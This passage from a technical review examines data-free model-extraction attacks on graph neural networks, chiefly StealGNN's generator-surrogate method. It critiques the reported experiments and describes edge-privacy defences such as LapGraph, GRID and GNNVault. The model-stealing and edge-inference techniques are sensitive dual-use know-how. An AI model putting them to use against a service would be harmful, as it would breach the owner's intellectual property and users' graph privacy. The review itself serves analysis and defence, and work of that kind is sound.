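Such queries can copy a GCN because its averaging step contains no learned weights. A surrogate that has learned W from isolated nodes can later apply the standard averaging to any real graph. This works best if both models have the same number of layers, which isn't always the case in the experiments. For Cora, the GCN victim has three layers and the default surrogate has two. The queries reveal nothing about the neighbour weights that a graph attention network (GAT) learns, because a node with only a self-loop always gives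 itself a weight of 1.

**Cosine similarity.** The attacker compares the feature lists of every two nodes:

similarity of i and j = (Fᵢ · Fⱼ) / (‖Fᵢ‖ ‖Fⱼ‖)

Fᵢ is node i's feature list. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. An edge joins the nodes if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which Zhuang and colleagues set at 0.1. Two nodes with features (3, 0) and (3, 3) have a similarity of 9 / (3 × 4.24) = 0.71, so an edge would join them.

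This generator has no weights of its own, but its edges change with the features. A small change in the features normally leaves every edge as it was, so the threshold blocks the usual training signal. A node's similarity to itself is always 1, so with a high enough threshold, this method produces graphs that contain only self-loops.

The attacker learns the adjacency matrix directly, treating its 250 × 250 = 62,500 entries as adjustable numbers. A processing step removes negative values, averages the matrix with its transpose to make it symmetric, and scales the entries by the nodes' total edge weights, much as Kipf and Welling's formula does.

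The attacker trains the matrix by denoising. They set a random share of the feature values to zero and have a separate two-layer GCN restore them from the remaining features and the candidate matrix. Training adjusts the matrix to reduce the squared error of the restored values. An edge between similar nodes helps because the GCN can use one node's features to predict the other's missing values. The learned matrix therefore probably links similar nodes, as the cosine method does, but with weights that training can vary smoothly. The attacker learns nothing about the owner's edges from this matrix, which describes only the invented graph.

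### The contest between generator and surrogate

The attacker submits the invented graph to the victim and gets back a hard label for every node. The surrogate produces probabilities for the same nodes, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two:

L = −Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the victim's label for node i, and the sum runs over all nodes in the graph. A node adds 0.11 to the loss if pᵢ is 0.9, and 1.61 if pᵢ is 0.2.

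The generator's loss is −L when the attacker uses a single surrogate, so training changes the generator in whatever direction makes the surrogate's predictions worse. Zhuang and colleagues write the whole contest as

min over S, max over G of E[D(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

The generator G turns random numbers z into a graph. For that graph, V is the output of the victim, which never changes, and S is the output of the surrogate. D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over many draws of z.

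Training proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker gives the generator and the surrogate random starting weights.
2. Keeping the surrogate fixed, the attacker generates a graph and updates the generator to increase the disagreement. They do this twice.
3. Keeping the generator fixed, the attacker generates a graph, obtains the victim's labels and updates the surrogate to match them. They do this five times, with fresh noise each time.
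4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the query budget runs out.

Zhuang and colleagues set the budget at 100 and call it the total number of queries. In their algorithm, however, it is the number of rounds of steps 2 and 3, and the attacker submits several graphs in each round. The actual number of queries depends on how the attacker trains the generator.

| How the attacker trains the generator | Graphs submitted per generator update | Graphs per round | Graphs in 100 rounds | Node labels received |
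|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated victim gradients (Type I) | 3 | 11 | 1,100 | 275,000 |
| Surrogate's gradients alone (Type II) | 1 | 7 | 700 | 175,000 |
| Disagreement between two surrogates (Type III) | 0 | 5 | 500 | 125,000 |

These totals follow from the published settings, assuming that the two surrogates in a Type III attack train on the same labelled graphs. Even the smallest total is about 46 times the number of nodes in Cora.

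Zhuang and colleagues train the generator at a learning rate of 0.000001 with Adam, a standard method in which one update usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Over the attack's 200 generator updates, a typical weight would therefore move by at most about 0.0002. Starting weights are usually in the hundredths or larger, so the trained generator should produce almost the same graphs as the untrained one. Yet Zhuang and colleagues report much better copies from trained generators than from untrained ones. The printed learning rate may be a mistake, or something other than the contest may explain the difference. The separate denoising step could contribute in the learned-matrix version, but the other two versions don't have one.

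### Estimating the victim's gradients

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how changing its weights would affect the loss. The weights affect the loss through the graph the generator produces. The attacker owns the generator, so they can compute exactly how its weights affect the graph. But the graph's effect on the loss depends partly on the victim, whose weights the attacker can't see.

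In a Type I attack, the attacker estimates this effect with extra queries. They nudge the graph in a random direction u and measure how the loss changes:

estimated gradient = d · (L(G + εu) − L(G)) / ε · u

G is the generated graph, d is the number of values in it that can change, ε is the size of the nudge, and u has length 1.

Suppose the graph has only two values, so d = 2, and the attacker chooses ε = 0.01 and u = (1, 0). The loss rises from 0.500 to 0.503. The slope in that direction is 0.003/0.01 = 0.3, and the estimate is 2 × 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). This estimate shows that increasing the first value raises the loss, but gives no information about the second.

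The factor d makes the estimate correct on average over random directions. If the attacker also tries u = (0, 1) and the loss rises to 0.501, the estimate is 2 × 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.2). The average of the two estimates is (0.3, 0.1), the true slope in each direction.

Zhuang and colleagues also average over two directions, but a Cora-sized graph has 358,250 feature values, so each estimate covers a tiny part of the possible changes. A very rough estimate can still work, as long as it points towards more disagreement. Truong and colleagues used a single direction for images with about 3,000 values and obtained good copies, but when they reversed the sign of the estimate at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%.

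Truong and colleagues nudged the images rather than the generator's weights because the generator has millions of weights, and estimating their effects one direction at a time would take far too many queries. StealGNN does the same with graphs. Each estimate requires the loss at the original graph and at one nudged graph per direction, so a Type I update submits three graphs, the original and two nudged versions.

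### Why hard labels undermine the estimate

The method of Truong and colleagues relies on class probabilities, which shift slightly when the input does. The victim model in StealGNN returns only hard labels, which seldom change after a small change to the input.

In the worked example, a loss of 0.500 for a single node means that the surrogate gives the victim's label a probability of 60.7%, and a loss of 0.503 means that this has fallen to 60.5%. If the victim returned the same label both times, the whole change came from the surrogate. The attacker has then used queries to estimate roughly the surrogate's gradient, which they could have computed exactly without querying the victim.

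The victim affects the estimate only if a label flips. With two classes, a flip in the example would raise the loss to 0.93, and the estimate would jump from (0.6, 0) to about (86, 0). The attacker would get many estimates that reflect only the surrogate and an occasional huge one that also reflects the victim. Flips should be very rare for a graph of realistic size. If ε is 0.01 and the nudge is spread over all 358,250 feature values of a Cora-sized graph, each value changes by only about 0.00002. Any of the graph's 250 nodes could change label, but only if it were extremely close to the boundary between two classes. A larger nudge would cause more flips, but the estimate would be a less accurate measure of the effect of small changes.

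Zhuang and colleagues recognise that hard labels can't be used directly for this estimate, and they apply label smoothing, which replaces a label such as (1, 0) with a softer one such as (0.9, 0.1). As they describe it, smoothing doesn't seem to solve the problem. The softened label is computed from the hard label alone, so a node near the boundary gets the same (0.9, 0.1) as one far from it. If the nudge doesn't change the hard label, it doesn't change the softened label either, and any change in the loss still comes from the surrogate. Smoothing does make the jumps from flipped labels somewhat smaller.

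This argument rests on the formulas, and Zhuang and colleagues don't report how often the labels changed. It fits their finding that Type I and Type II attacks perform about equally well, although a generator that hardly changed would produce the same result. Work on image models also gives the argument some support. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) note that the attacks that estimate gradients assume access to probabilities, and use the surrogate's gradients instead for hard labels.

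### Using the surrogate's gradients alone

In a Type II attack, the attacker treats the victim's labels as fixed and uses the surrogate to compute how to change the graph. This avoids the extra queries that nudged graphs require, and Zhuang and colleagues recommend it when the service limits queries.

The update pushes the generator towards graphs on which the surrogate gives less probability to the label that the victim just returned. If the victim still returns that label for the changed graph, the models now disagree, and the surrogate can be trained on the difference. But the victim's label might change too, which the update can't account for. As the surrogate becomes more like the victim, its gradients should show more accurately where the two differ.

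This approach is weakest at the start of training, because a surrogate with random weights provides no information about the victim. Truong and colleagues cite a claim that, for this reason, the victim's gradients are indispensable early in training. Sanyal and colleagues avoid the problem by training a surrogate on 50,000 labelled images before using it to adjust the generator. StealGNN, by contrast, starts with both the surrogate and the generator untrained.

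Sanyal and colleagues also add a term to the generator's loss that rewards an even mix of classes, because a surrogate trained only on hard labels learns little about classes that rarely appear. StealGNN's losses contain no such term. This may not matter much on Pubmed, which has three classes, but on OGB-Arxiv, which has 40, the victim might rarely or never assign some classes to the invented nodes, leaving the surrogate with few or no examples of them.

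### Using two surrogates

A Type III attack trains two surrogates on the victim's labels and trains the generator to produce graphs on which their predictions differ. The generator's loss is the negative of the average standard deviation between those predictions. For example, the standard deviation is 0.3 if the surrogates give the class "red" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and zero if both give it 0.6.

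When the surrogates predict different labels for a node, at least one of them disagrees with the victim and can learn from the victim's answer. The attacker can find graphs that cause such disagreements without querying the victim, because both surrogates run on the attacker's own computer. This also lets the attacker compute the gradients exactly instead of estimating them from hard labels. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) uses the same idea for image models.

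The method can miss inputs on which both surrogates make the same mistake. Their predictions agree there, so nothing directs the generator towards those inputs. Shared mistakes could be common, since both surrogates learn from the same victim and may share an architecture. The surrogates also need to start with different weights or differ in some other way, because two identical surrogates trained on identical data would never disagree.

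At the end, the attacker keeps both surrogates and averages their probabilities. Averaging models often improves accuracy by itself, so a better result from a Type III attack wouldn't necessarily mean its generator produced better graphs. A fairer test would compare the Type III attack with two averaged surrogates from a Type II attack.

### What "data-free" still assumes

StealGNN uses no real data, which makes it stricter than some attacks on image models that are also called data-free. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* argues, for example, that the attack by Sanyal and colleagues isn't truly data-free, because it guides its generator with synthetic pictures of shapes on coloured backgrounds. But an attacker without data still needs a good deal of access to the victim model and some knowledge of it.

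The most demanding requirement is an interface that accepts whole invented graphs. If a service stores its own graph and only lets customers name a node, the attacker cannot submit the graphs that the generator produces. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a GNN to detect fraud, but such a bank probably wouldn't meet this requirement. It would probably run the model on its own records, which a customer could influence only by making real transactions.

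The service must also accept unusual values. Cora's features mark which words occur in a paper, but the generator produces fractions and negative numbers. The learned matrix also has fractional edges, so the service must accept weighted edges unless the attacker rounds them. A service that checked its inputs for plausible values could reject many of these graphs.

Companies that predict the properties of molecules have a better reason to accept graphs from customers, but their models usually label a whole molecule, whereas Zhuang and colleagues tested only node classification and link prediction. An invented molecule would also have to contain real atoms and plausible bonds to pass even a simple check.

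The attack suits inductive models. Zhuang and colleagues also report results for transductive models, but a service that made predictions only for its own nodes would have no reason to accept an invented graph. A GCN's software can process such a graph, but an attacker could submit one only if the owner allowed it.

The attacker must also know how many features each node has, because the victim model can't process nodes with the wrong number. Zhuang and colleagues expect the attacker to find this in the model's specifications, which is reasonable for a documented service. Knowing roughly what values the features take would also help.

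The surrogate needs one output for each class, so the attacker has to know the classes. They could collect class names from the victim model's predictions, but would miss any class that the model never predicted for the invented graphs. The documentation for a public service would probably list the classes.

Finally, the attacker has to choose settings without real data to test them on. Zhuang and colleagues chose a two-layer surrogate with 256 hidden units because it performed well across their datasets, and picked the similarity threshold by comparing results. An attacker without data can measure how well the surrogate agrees with the victim on invented graphs, but not on real ones. The attacker could copy the published settings, but these may not suit a new victim. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query counts leave out the queries used to find good settings, and that early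 tests suggested the results can be sensitive to these settings.

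## What the data-free experiments found

Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested StealGNN against three kinds of GNN (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) on Cora, Pubmed, Computers and OGB-Arxiv. The victims returned only hard labels, and the surrogate in the main tests was a two-layer GCN. For each victim, they combined the three attack types with the three ways of adding edges and ran each of the nine variants five times with different random seeds.

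Zhuang and colleagues attacked small GNNs. For each graph, they tried one to five layers and kept the model with the highest test accuracy as the victim. The victims for node classification never had more than three layers. On every graph except OGB-Arxiv, they trained the victim on only 20 labelled nodes per class, which is 140 nodes for Cora and 60 for Pubmed.

One control trained the surrogate on the victim's real training data, and the other trained it on random graphs from an untrained generator. The table gives accuracy / fidelity in per cent for the GCN victims, tested on nodes absent from training.

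| Surrogate trained on | Cora | Pubmed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (victim's own accuracy) | 80.6 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 66.8 |
| Real data | 81.1 / 92.8 | 77.1 / 97.9 | 79.5 / 87.3 | 63.5 / 85.9 |
| Random graphs | 69.8 / 81.8 | 62.8 / 76.5 | 51.1 / 63.9 | 49.7 / 68.6 |
| Type I, self-loops only | 80.7 / 93.6 | 75.9 / 89.6 | 68.9 / 80.7 | 60.2 / 82.3 |
| Type I, learned edges | 80.9 / 94.0 | 76.8 / 96.0 | 70.1 / 82.8 | 61.8 / 81.0 |
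| Type II, self-loops only | 79.8 / 92.8 | 74.2 / 86.6 | 69.6 / 83.0 | 60.4 / 83.3 |
| Type II, learned edges | 81.1 / 93.7 | 76.7 / 95.0 | 69.6 / 83.3 | 62.6 / 81.0 |
| Type III, self-loops only | 80.8 / 93.4 | 76.4 / 94.5 | 70.1 / 83.2 | 62.1 / 81.2 |
| Type III, learned edges | 81.3 / 93.8 | 76.9 / 95.1 | 70.2 / 83.6 | 62.9 / 80.8 |

On Cora and Pubmed, the best surrogates were about as accurate as the victim. All nine variants fell short by 10 to 12 points on Computers and by 4 to 7 points on OGB-Arxiv. The gap also depended on the victim's architecture. On OGB-Arxiv, it was 2 to 3 points for a GAT but 11 to 12 for GraphSAGE.

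Zhuang and colleagues conclude that Type III is the best attack and learned edges the best structure, but the evidence for GCN victims is weak. On Cora, Type III with learned edges scored 81.3% and Type II scored 81.1%, and each varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs. Type III also averages two surrogates, which could produce a lead of that size by itself.

### What the controls measure

StealGNN's 94% fidelity is close to the 93% that the real-data control reached on Cora. If that control used only the 140 training nodes, the victim had probably learned their labels almost perfectly, so its answers would be close to the true labels. The control would then be little more than a second GCN trained on the same data, and two such GCNs seem to agree on roughly 93% of Cora's nodes even when neither copies the other. A fidelity of 94% may therefore not indicate a close copy, but StealGNN's achievement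 is to reach that level without the data.

The random graphs are harder to interpret because Zhuang and colleagues don't say how they drew the edges. They found elsewhere that dense invented graphs produce worse surrogates. If the random graphs were dense, some of the 11-point gap on Cora could come from the edges rather than from the untrained generator. The paper doesn't test the untrained generator with only self-loops, which would settle this. If the edges have a large effect, that would also help explain how the attack could work with a learning rate so low that the generator should hardly change.

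### Copying a GNN without edges

On Cora, surrogates trained only on isolated nodes did almost as well as other surrogates. In a Type I attack, surrogates trained with only self-loops reached 80.7% accuracy and those trained with learned edges reached 80.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This is expected for a GCN victim, because its averaging step has no learned weights to copy.

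GAT and GraphSAGE victims are more revealing because they do learn how to treat neighbours. Isolated nodes provide no information about a GAT's neighbour weights. The GraphSAGE models that Shchur and colleagues tested have separate weights for a node's own features, which causes a similar problem. Suppose W₁ multiplies the node's features x and W₂ multiplies its neighbours' average. If the node's only neighbour is itself, the layer computes

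W₁x + W₂x = (W₁ + W₂)x

The attacker can learn the sum of the two matrices from such queries but not how it divides between them.

Even so, self-loop surrogates agreed with the GAT on about 93% of Cora's nodes and with GraphSAGE on 93% to 94%. High fidelity on Cora is therefore poor evidence that an attack has copied what is distinctive about how the victim uses neighbours.

High fidelity is easier to reach on Cora because linked papers usually share a subject. Shchur and colleagues tested label propagation, which ignores features and spreads the known labels along edges, and it classified 74.4% of Cora's nodes correctly. When most neighbours belong to the same class, many ways of weighting them lead to the same prediction. *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* supports this explanation, since homophily was the main factor behind high fidelity in its experiments on attackers who lack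 the edges.

Edges made more difference on the Computers dataset. Against a GAT, a Type I attack reached 65.7% accuracy and 73.5% fidelity with self-loops, and 70.7% and 81.2% when the attacker linked similar nodes. The improvement was similar for GraphSAGE.

In a separate test, the attacker had either the real edges or the real features and generated the other. With real edges and generated features, accuracy on Computers was 74.5%, about four points above the best fully synthetic attack on the GCN. On Cora, real edges did not improve accuracy (80.5% against 81.3%). The comparison is loose because Zhuang and colleagues don't say which type of victim model they used in this test, but it also suggests that structure matters more on Computers.

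### The puzzle of the edge threshold

On Cora and Computers, Zhuang and colleagues varied the similarity threshold for adding an edge from 0.005 to 0.11. Low thresholds gave dense graphs and worse surrogates, which they attribute to the graphs being too unlike real ones. They report that performance drops sharply above 0.11 because almost no edges remain.

That last finding is hard to reconcile with the self-loop results. A similarity graph with no edges left is a self-loop graph, and on Cora, self-loops and similarity edges both gave 80.7% accuracy in a Type I attack. Removing the last few edges therefore shouldn't ruin the attack.

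The chosen threshold of 0.1 may already have removed nearly all the edges. If two nodes have independent random features centred on zero, their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For Cora, with 1,433 features, this is 0.026, so only about one pair of nodes in 13,000 would exceed 0.1. That leaves two or three edges in a graph of 250 nodes. For OGB-Arxiv, which has 128 features, the same threshold would give each node about 32 neighbours in a graph of that size.

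These estimates are rough because the generator's features may not be independent. If they are roughly right, the similarity and self-loop attacks on Cora were nearly the same experiment. The estimates also suggest that an attacker should adjust the threshold to the number of features.

### Surrogates more accurate than their victims

Some surrogates classified the test nodes more accurately than the victim they were trained to copy. Across the three types of victim, this happened in 25 of 27 comparisons on Cora and 14 of 27 on Pubmed, but never on Computers or OGB-Arxiv. These counts use differences recalculated from the published accuracies, because some of the differences printed in the paper don't match them. For instance, the paper marks a surrogate with 76.74% accuracy on Pubmed as more accurate than a victim with 76.76%.

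Zhuang and colleagues suggest that real training data contains noise, while generated graphs are cleaner and better suited to training a surrogate. But the labels for those graphs come from the victim, which learned from the noisy data, so the surrogate should inherit many of the victim's errors. Their explanation also doesn't account for the real-data control, which beat all three victims on Cora by about half a point.

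Many of the surrogates' leads over their victims are small enough to be variation between runs. On Cora, the best surrogate of the GCN led by 0.7 points, and the victim's accuracy varied by 0.7 points between runs. On Pubmed, the largest lead was also 0.7 points, against a GAT, and the surrogate's accuracy varied by the same amount.

On Cora, the surrogate's leads over the GAT and GraphSAGE victims reached 2.1 and 2.2 points, more than chance variation between runs would explain. But the surrogate was a GCN, unlike these victims. The GCN victim was also more accurate than the GAT and GraphSAGE victims, by 1.0 and 1.3 points, so about half of the surrogate's lead might come from using a GCN.

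That advantage may not carry over to other splits of the data. Shchur and colleagues found that a GAT beat a GCN by 0.9 points on one split of Cora into training and test nodes, and lost by 1.1 points on another. Zhuang and colleagues say their five runs used different random seeds but don't mention different splits.

They repeated the attacks on GCN victims trained on 60% of the nodes. The victim's accuracy on Cora rose to 88.7%, and the best surrogate reached 88.1%. None of the 12 surrogates in this test beat its victim. Noise does less harm when there is more training data, so this result doesn't rule out their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a victim trained on 140 nodes has plenty of room for improvement.

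Zhuang and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues in support of the noise explanation, but Shen's results suggest the opposite. In Shen's main comparison, which used GraphSAGE surrogates and an attacker who knew the edges, 53 of 54 surrogates were less accurate than the victim.

### Fixed graphs and link prediction

StealGNN did better in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are already in the graph during training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GCN victims, with the range over all nine variants. Link prediction on OGB-Arxiv ran out of memory.

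| Task | Surrogate trained on | Cora | Pubmed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node labels, transductive | real data | 83.9 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 65.0 |
| | random graphs | 72.2 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 50.3 |
| | StealGNN's graphs | 82.4–83.9 | 78.2–79.4 | 82.8–83.7 | 63.2–65.2 |
| Link prediction | (victim's own accuracy) | 89.7 | 88.1 | 93.8 | not tested |
| | real data | 89.6 | 87.7 | 90.7 | not tested |
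| | random graphs | 80.1 | 72.9 | 80.7 | not tested |
| | StealGNN's graphs | 89.1–90.8 | 84.2–88.3 | 84.5–87.5 | not tested |

In the transductive tests on Computers, the accuracy of StealGNN's surrogates rose from about 70% to 83%, closing the large gap with the real-data control. Their fidelity rose from 81–84% to 89–91% on Computers and from 81–83% to 91–93% on OGB-Arxiv.

Zhuang and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack is versatile, but they don't explain the improvement. The surrogate trains on invented graphs in both settings, so it gains no direct knowledge of the real nodes. The transductive victim may be better, but the real-data control improved by only 4 points on Computers, compared with about 13 for StealGNN. The random-graph control improved by 21 points, although its generator never learned anything. The improvement probably came from something about the victim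 or the test. The paper doesn't report the transductive victims' accuracy, which would have helped to identify the cause.

In link prediction, the surrogates matched the GCN victim on Cora and came close on Pubmed, but trailed it by 6 to 9 points on Computers. Zhuang and colleagues report no fidelity figures for this task and don't describe how they chose the unlinked test pairs, a choice that affects how hard the task is.

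The results for GATs are less certain because two tables give different accuracies for the victim models. For link prediction on Cora, one table lists the GAT victim's accuracy as 84.2%, while the differences printed in the other imply 89.7%. The best surrogate scored 89.5%, so it either roughly matched the victim or beat it by about five points.

### What 100 queries cost

Each of the 100 "queries" in the budget is a whole round of training, which uses several graphs of 250 nodes. The attacker therefore receives between 125,000 node labels (from 500 graphs) for Type III and 275,000 (from 1,100 graphs) for Type I, compared with the 25,000 that one graph per query would give.

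The Type III figure could be higher. As printed, the algorithm updates the generator in the ordinary way and then, for Type III, updates it again using the disagreement between the surrogates. It doesn't specify the source of the gradient for the ordinary update in a Type III attack. If that update also queries the victim, as it does in the other two types, the total rises to 700 or 1,100 graphs.

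*MAZE* counts queries more strictly for image models. It includes every image in a batch and every extra image used to estimate a gradient, and its default budget is 30 million queries. If each node is counted as a query in the same way, StealGNN uses far fewer than that, but far more than "100 queries" suggests. The strain on a service would depend on whether it charged or set limits by request, graph or node.

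An attacker with real data would need far fewer nodes. The real-data control for Cora may have needed only 140 labelled nodes to match the result of at least 125,000 invented ones. When Zhuang and colleagues gradually increased the share of real training data, they found an attacker would need a substantial proportion of it to match StealGNN. For the small graphs, though, the entire training set is only a few dozen to a few hundred nodes.

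OGB-Arxiv is the exception. Its training set has about 90,000 nodes, and 125,000 invented nodes provide only about 3,000 labels per class on average. Having so few labels could be one reason the surrogates fell short there. Zhuang and colleagues report results only for a budget of 100, so it is unknown whether a larger budget would help or how small a budget could still produce a good copy.

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) criticise existing extraction attacks on GNNs for relying heavily on queries and assuming that services impose no hard limit on them.

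### The choice of surrogate and graph size

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can still build a useful surrogate. Zhuang and colleagues tried all nine pairings of GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE victims and surrogates, using a Type I attack with similarity edges. Every pairing produced a useful surrogate, and GCN surrogates were the most consistent.

The surrogate's size mattered more. Two layers with 256 hidden units tended to give the best accuracy, while surrogates with only 16 hidden units did much worse. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that larger surrogates are better at copying an unknown architecture. A larger surrogate takes some extra computing time but no extra queries.

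The experiments also varied the size of the invented graphs from 5 to 400 nodes on Cora and Pubmed. Graphs of 50 nodes were enough to produce satisfactory copies, though accuracy on Pubmed tended to improve with larger graphs. With 50 nodes per graph, the full attack would need only 25,000 to 55,000 labels, a fifth as many as at the default size. This is the paper's best sign that an attacker could use fewer labels, although the number of graphs would stay the same.

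### Conditions that the experiments left out

Zhuang and colleagues ran every attack on victim models they had trained themselves, not on a commercial service, and those models accepted any graph the generator produced. Restricting the generator to graphs that pass a real service's input checks could make the surrogate worse, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

Zhuang and colleagues also didn't test StealGNN against a service that monitors queries, though they suggest that a service could respond to suspicious query patterns. An account that submits hundreds of graphs of exactly 250 nodes, with features unlike those in other customers' graphs, might attract attention.

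The choice of graphs also favours the attack, since all four are homophilic and Zhao and colleagues later found heterophilic graphs consistently harder to steal from. Zhuang and colleagues' motivating example, a fraud detector, might well run on a heterophilic graph, because fraudsters often deal with honest customers. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't test whether a surrogate would help an attacker find transactions that the original detector lets through. High overall fidelity wouldn't show that it does, because a surrogate could agree with the original on 94% of transactions and still be wrong about most of the rare ones that matter to the attacker.

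## What defences have been shown to stop

To keep edges private, an owner can alter the graph before the model uses it, alter the answers before customers see them, or hide which memory locations the model reads. Protecting the model from being copied requires different defences, because a thief can train a surrogate on correct labels.

### Altering the graph

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a program outputs. In a graph, the record is usually one edge. A randomised program M has edge-level differential privacy if, for every two graphs G and G′ that differ by one edge and every set O of possible outputs,

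P(M(G) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(G′) ∈ O) + δ

Under edge-level differential privacy, whatever an attacker sees is at most e^ε times as likely with a given edge as without it, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Zari and colleagues tested this kind of protection against their own node-injection attack, using LapGraph, a method from the LinkTeller paper. LapGraph adds random noise of typical size 1/ε to every entry of the adjacency matrix, then sets the N largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0, where N is a noisy estimate of the number of edges. The GCN trains on the resulting graph and uses it to answer queries.

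In a sparse graph, this replaces most of the edges unless ε is large. The table gives the expected result for a graph with as many nodes and edges as Cora, assuming the noise on N is negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Share of edges in the noisy graph that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 18% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 91% |

On Flickr and two Twitch graphs, LapGraph reduced the attack's F1 by 71.9% on average and the GCN's own F1 by about 3.2%. There was a trade-off within these averages, since the attack failed almost completely when ε was small, but the GCN came close to its normal performance only from ε = 7 upwards, where the formal guarantee is very weak. On the Twitch graphs, the GCN's F1 also had little room to fall, because it was below about 0.4 even without the defence.

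Much of the protection comes from generating a new noisy graph whenever a user adds a node, as Zari and colleagues do. Every prediction then changes, so the attacker can't easily tell which changes the new node caused. In the LinkTeller tests, LapGraph ran only once, and at large ε the attack worked nearly as well as with no defence.

Redrawing also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. An attacker who injects 50 nodes into a service with ε = 1 sees graphs with a combined ε of about 50. The attacker might also average the predictions over many noisy graphs to cancel the noise. Zari and colleagues don't test this attack.

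*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (Fu and Chen, 2025) argues that protecting single edges doesn't protect a graph's overall structure, such as its communities or its most connected members. The definition of edge-level differential privacy supports this objection. When two graphs differ by one edge, the probability of any output can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. When they differ by k edges, that limit rises to e^(kε), which is almost 500 million for 20 edges at ε = 1.

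Their attacker knows the nodes, their features and roughly how many edges there are. The attacker ranks all pairs by similarity or influence and reports that number of pairs from the top. Fu and Chen measure the leak as

|real edges ∩ reported edges| / |real edges ∪ reported edges|

The leak is the number of real edges the attacker reports, divided by the number of edges that are real, reported or both. This is stricter than precision. If the attacker reports the right number of edges and 30% of them are real, the leak is 0.3/1.7, or 18%. The influence-based attack reached 100%, a complete reconstruction. Each of the six edge-level defences tested, including the Laplace method from the LinkTeller paper, either left the graph exposed or severely reduced the model's accuracy.

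Fu and Chen's own defence, Private Graph Reconstruction, trains the model on a synthetic graph that contains none of the real edges. It alternates between training a GNN on the current synthetic graph and adjusting that graph based on how changes to it would affect the trained GNN's performance. On four graphs and three types of GNN, the defence greatly reduced the leak and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1%. An attacker who knew how the defence worked gained at most 0.4%.

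A low score on this measure may not mean that the structure is safe. A synthetic graph could preserve the original's communities without sharing any of its edges, by linking different pairs of nodes within each community. An attacker who recovered that synthetic graph exactly would score zero. Fu and Chen report that a second measure gave consistent results, but a synthetic graph that trains an equally good model probably has to preserve some information about which nodes belong together. The basic version has no formal privacy guarantee, although an extension called DP-PGR adds edge-level differential privacy.

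### Disguising the answers

*GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the class probabilities and leaves the graph and the model unchanged. It is mainly meant to defend against the similarity attack, which infers an edge when two nodes' predictions are alike. The noise makes linked nodes look only as similar as nodes several steps apart. If it made them as different as possible, an attacker who knew about the defence could look for unusually different pairs.

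The defence adds noise only to "core nodes", chosen so that every edge connects to at least one of them. In the four-node ring from the earlier examples, nodes 1 and 3 would be enough. Adding noise to both ends of an edge would take more computation, and the two changes could cancel out.

GRID also requires each node's most likely class to stay the same, so the model loses no accuracy. For example, it could change the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), but not to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). With suitable settings, GRID reduced the accuracy of similarity attacks to about 50%, roughly the same as guessing, on three citation graphs and two chemical graphs.

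GRID can still make a model's output less useful to some customers. A bank that ranks transactions by their probability of fraud, for example, would get a distorted ranking even if every label were right. GRID's formal guarantee also covers only the labels, so a better attack might still find edges. And noise that preserves labels can't hide what can be inferred from them. With two classes, the correlation between two nodes' probabilities is always 1 if they have the same label and −1 if they don't, and noise that preserves the labels can't change it.

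### What a cache attacker would still see

LapGraph, Private Graph Reconstruction and GRID are all designed to stop attackers who see only the model's answers. Xu and colleagues didn't test any defence against their cache attack, so whether these three would stop it can only be inferred from how they work.

Like noisy aggregation, GRID shouldn't hinder the cache attack, because the GPU reads the neighbours' features before there are any predictions to disguise.

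Altering the graph should help, because the GPU would then read the features of a node's neighbours in the altered graph. If LapGraph protected a graph of Cora's size with ε = 7, only 60% of the edges recovered by a perfect cache attack would be real. With ε = 1, about 21 of some 5,300 would be real. Private Graph Reconstruction would leak only synthetic edges if the service also used the synthetic graph to answer queries, but real edges would leak if it used that graph only for training and looked up the real neighbours when answering queries.

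Redrawing the noise helps against node injection but would be a mistake against cache attacks. At ε = 7, two independently drawn noisy graphs of Cora's size would share about 1,900 real edges and only about one false edge. A cache attacker who recovered both could therefore identify over a third of the real edges almost without error.

### Putting the edges in an enclave

Another defence keeps the real graph but moves it into a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the operating system can't read. *Graph in the Vault* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with Intel's SGX. All four researchers later worked on the cache attack.

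SGX reserves only 128 MB of memory for enclaves, too little for many graphs and their features. Their system, GNNVault, therefore splits the model in two:

1. The owner builds a substitute graph by linking each node to the two nodes with the most similar features.
2. The owner trains a GCN on the substitute graph. This "backbone" runs outside the enclave and can use a GPU.
3. The owner freezes the backbone and trains a smaller GCN, the "rectifier", to correct the backbone's results using the real edges.
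4. The rectifier and the real edges stay inside the enclave. Data passes only inwards, apart from the final hard label.

Ding and colleagues compared several ways of connecting the backbone and the rectifier. In the parallel design, each layer of the rectifier corrects the matching layer of the backbone. In the cascaded design, the backbone finishes first, and the rectifier then receives the outputs of all the backbone's layers together. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CoraFull is a larger version of Cora with 70 classes.

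| Graph | Ordinary GCN | Backbone alone | GNNVault, parallel | GNNVault, cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4 | 60.2 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
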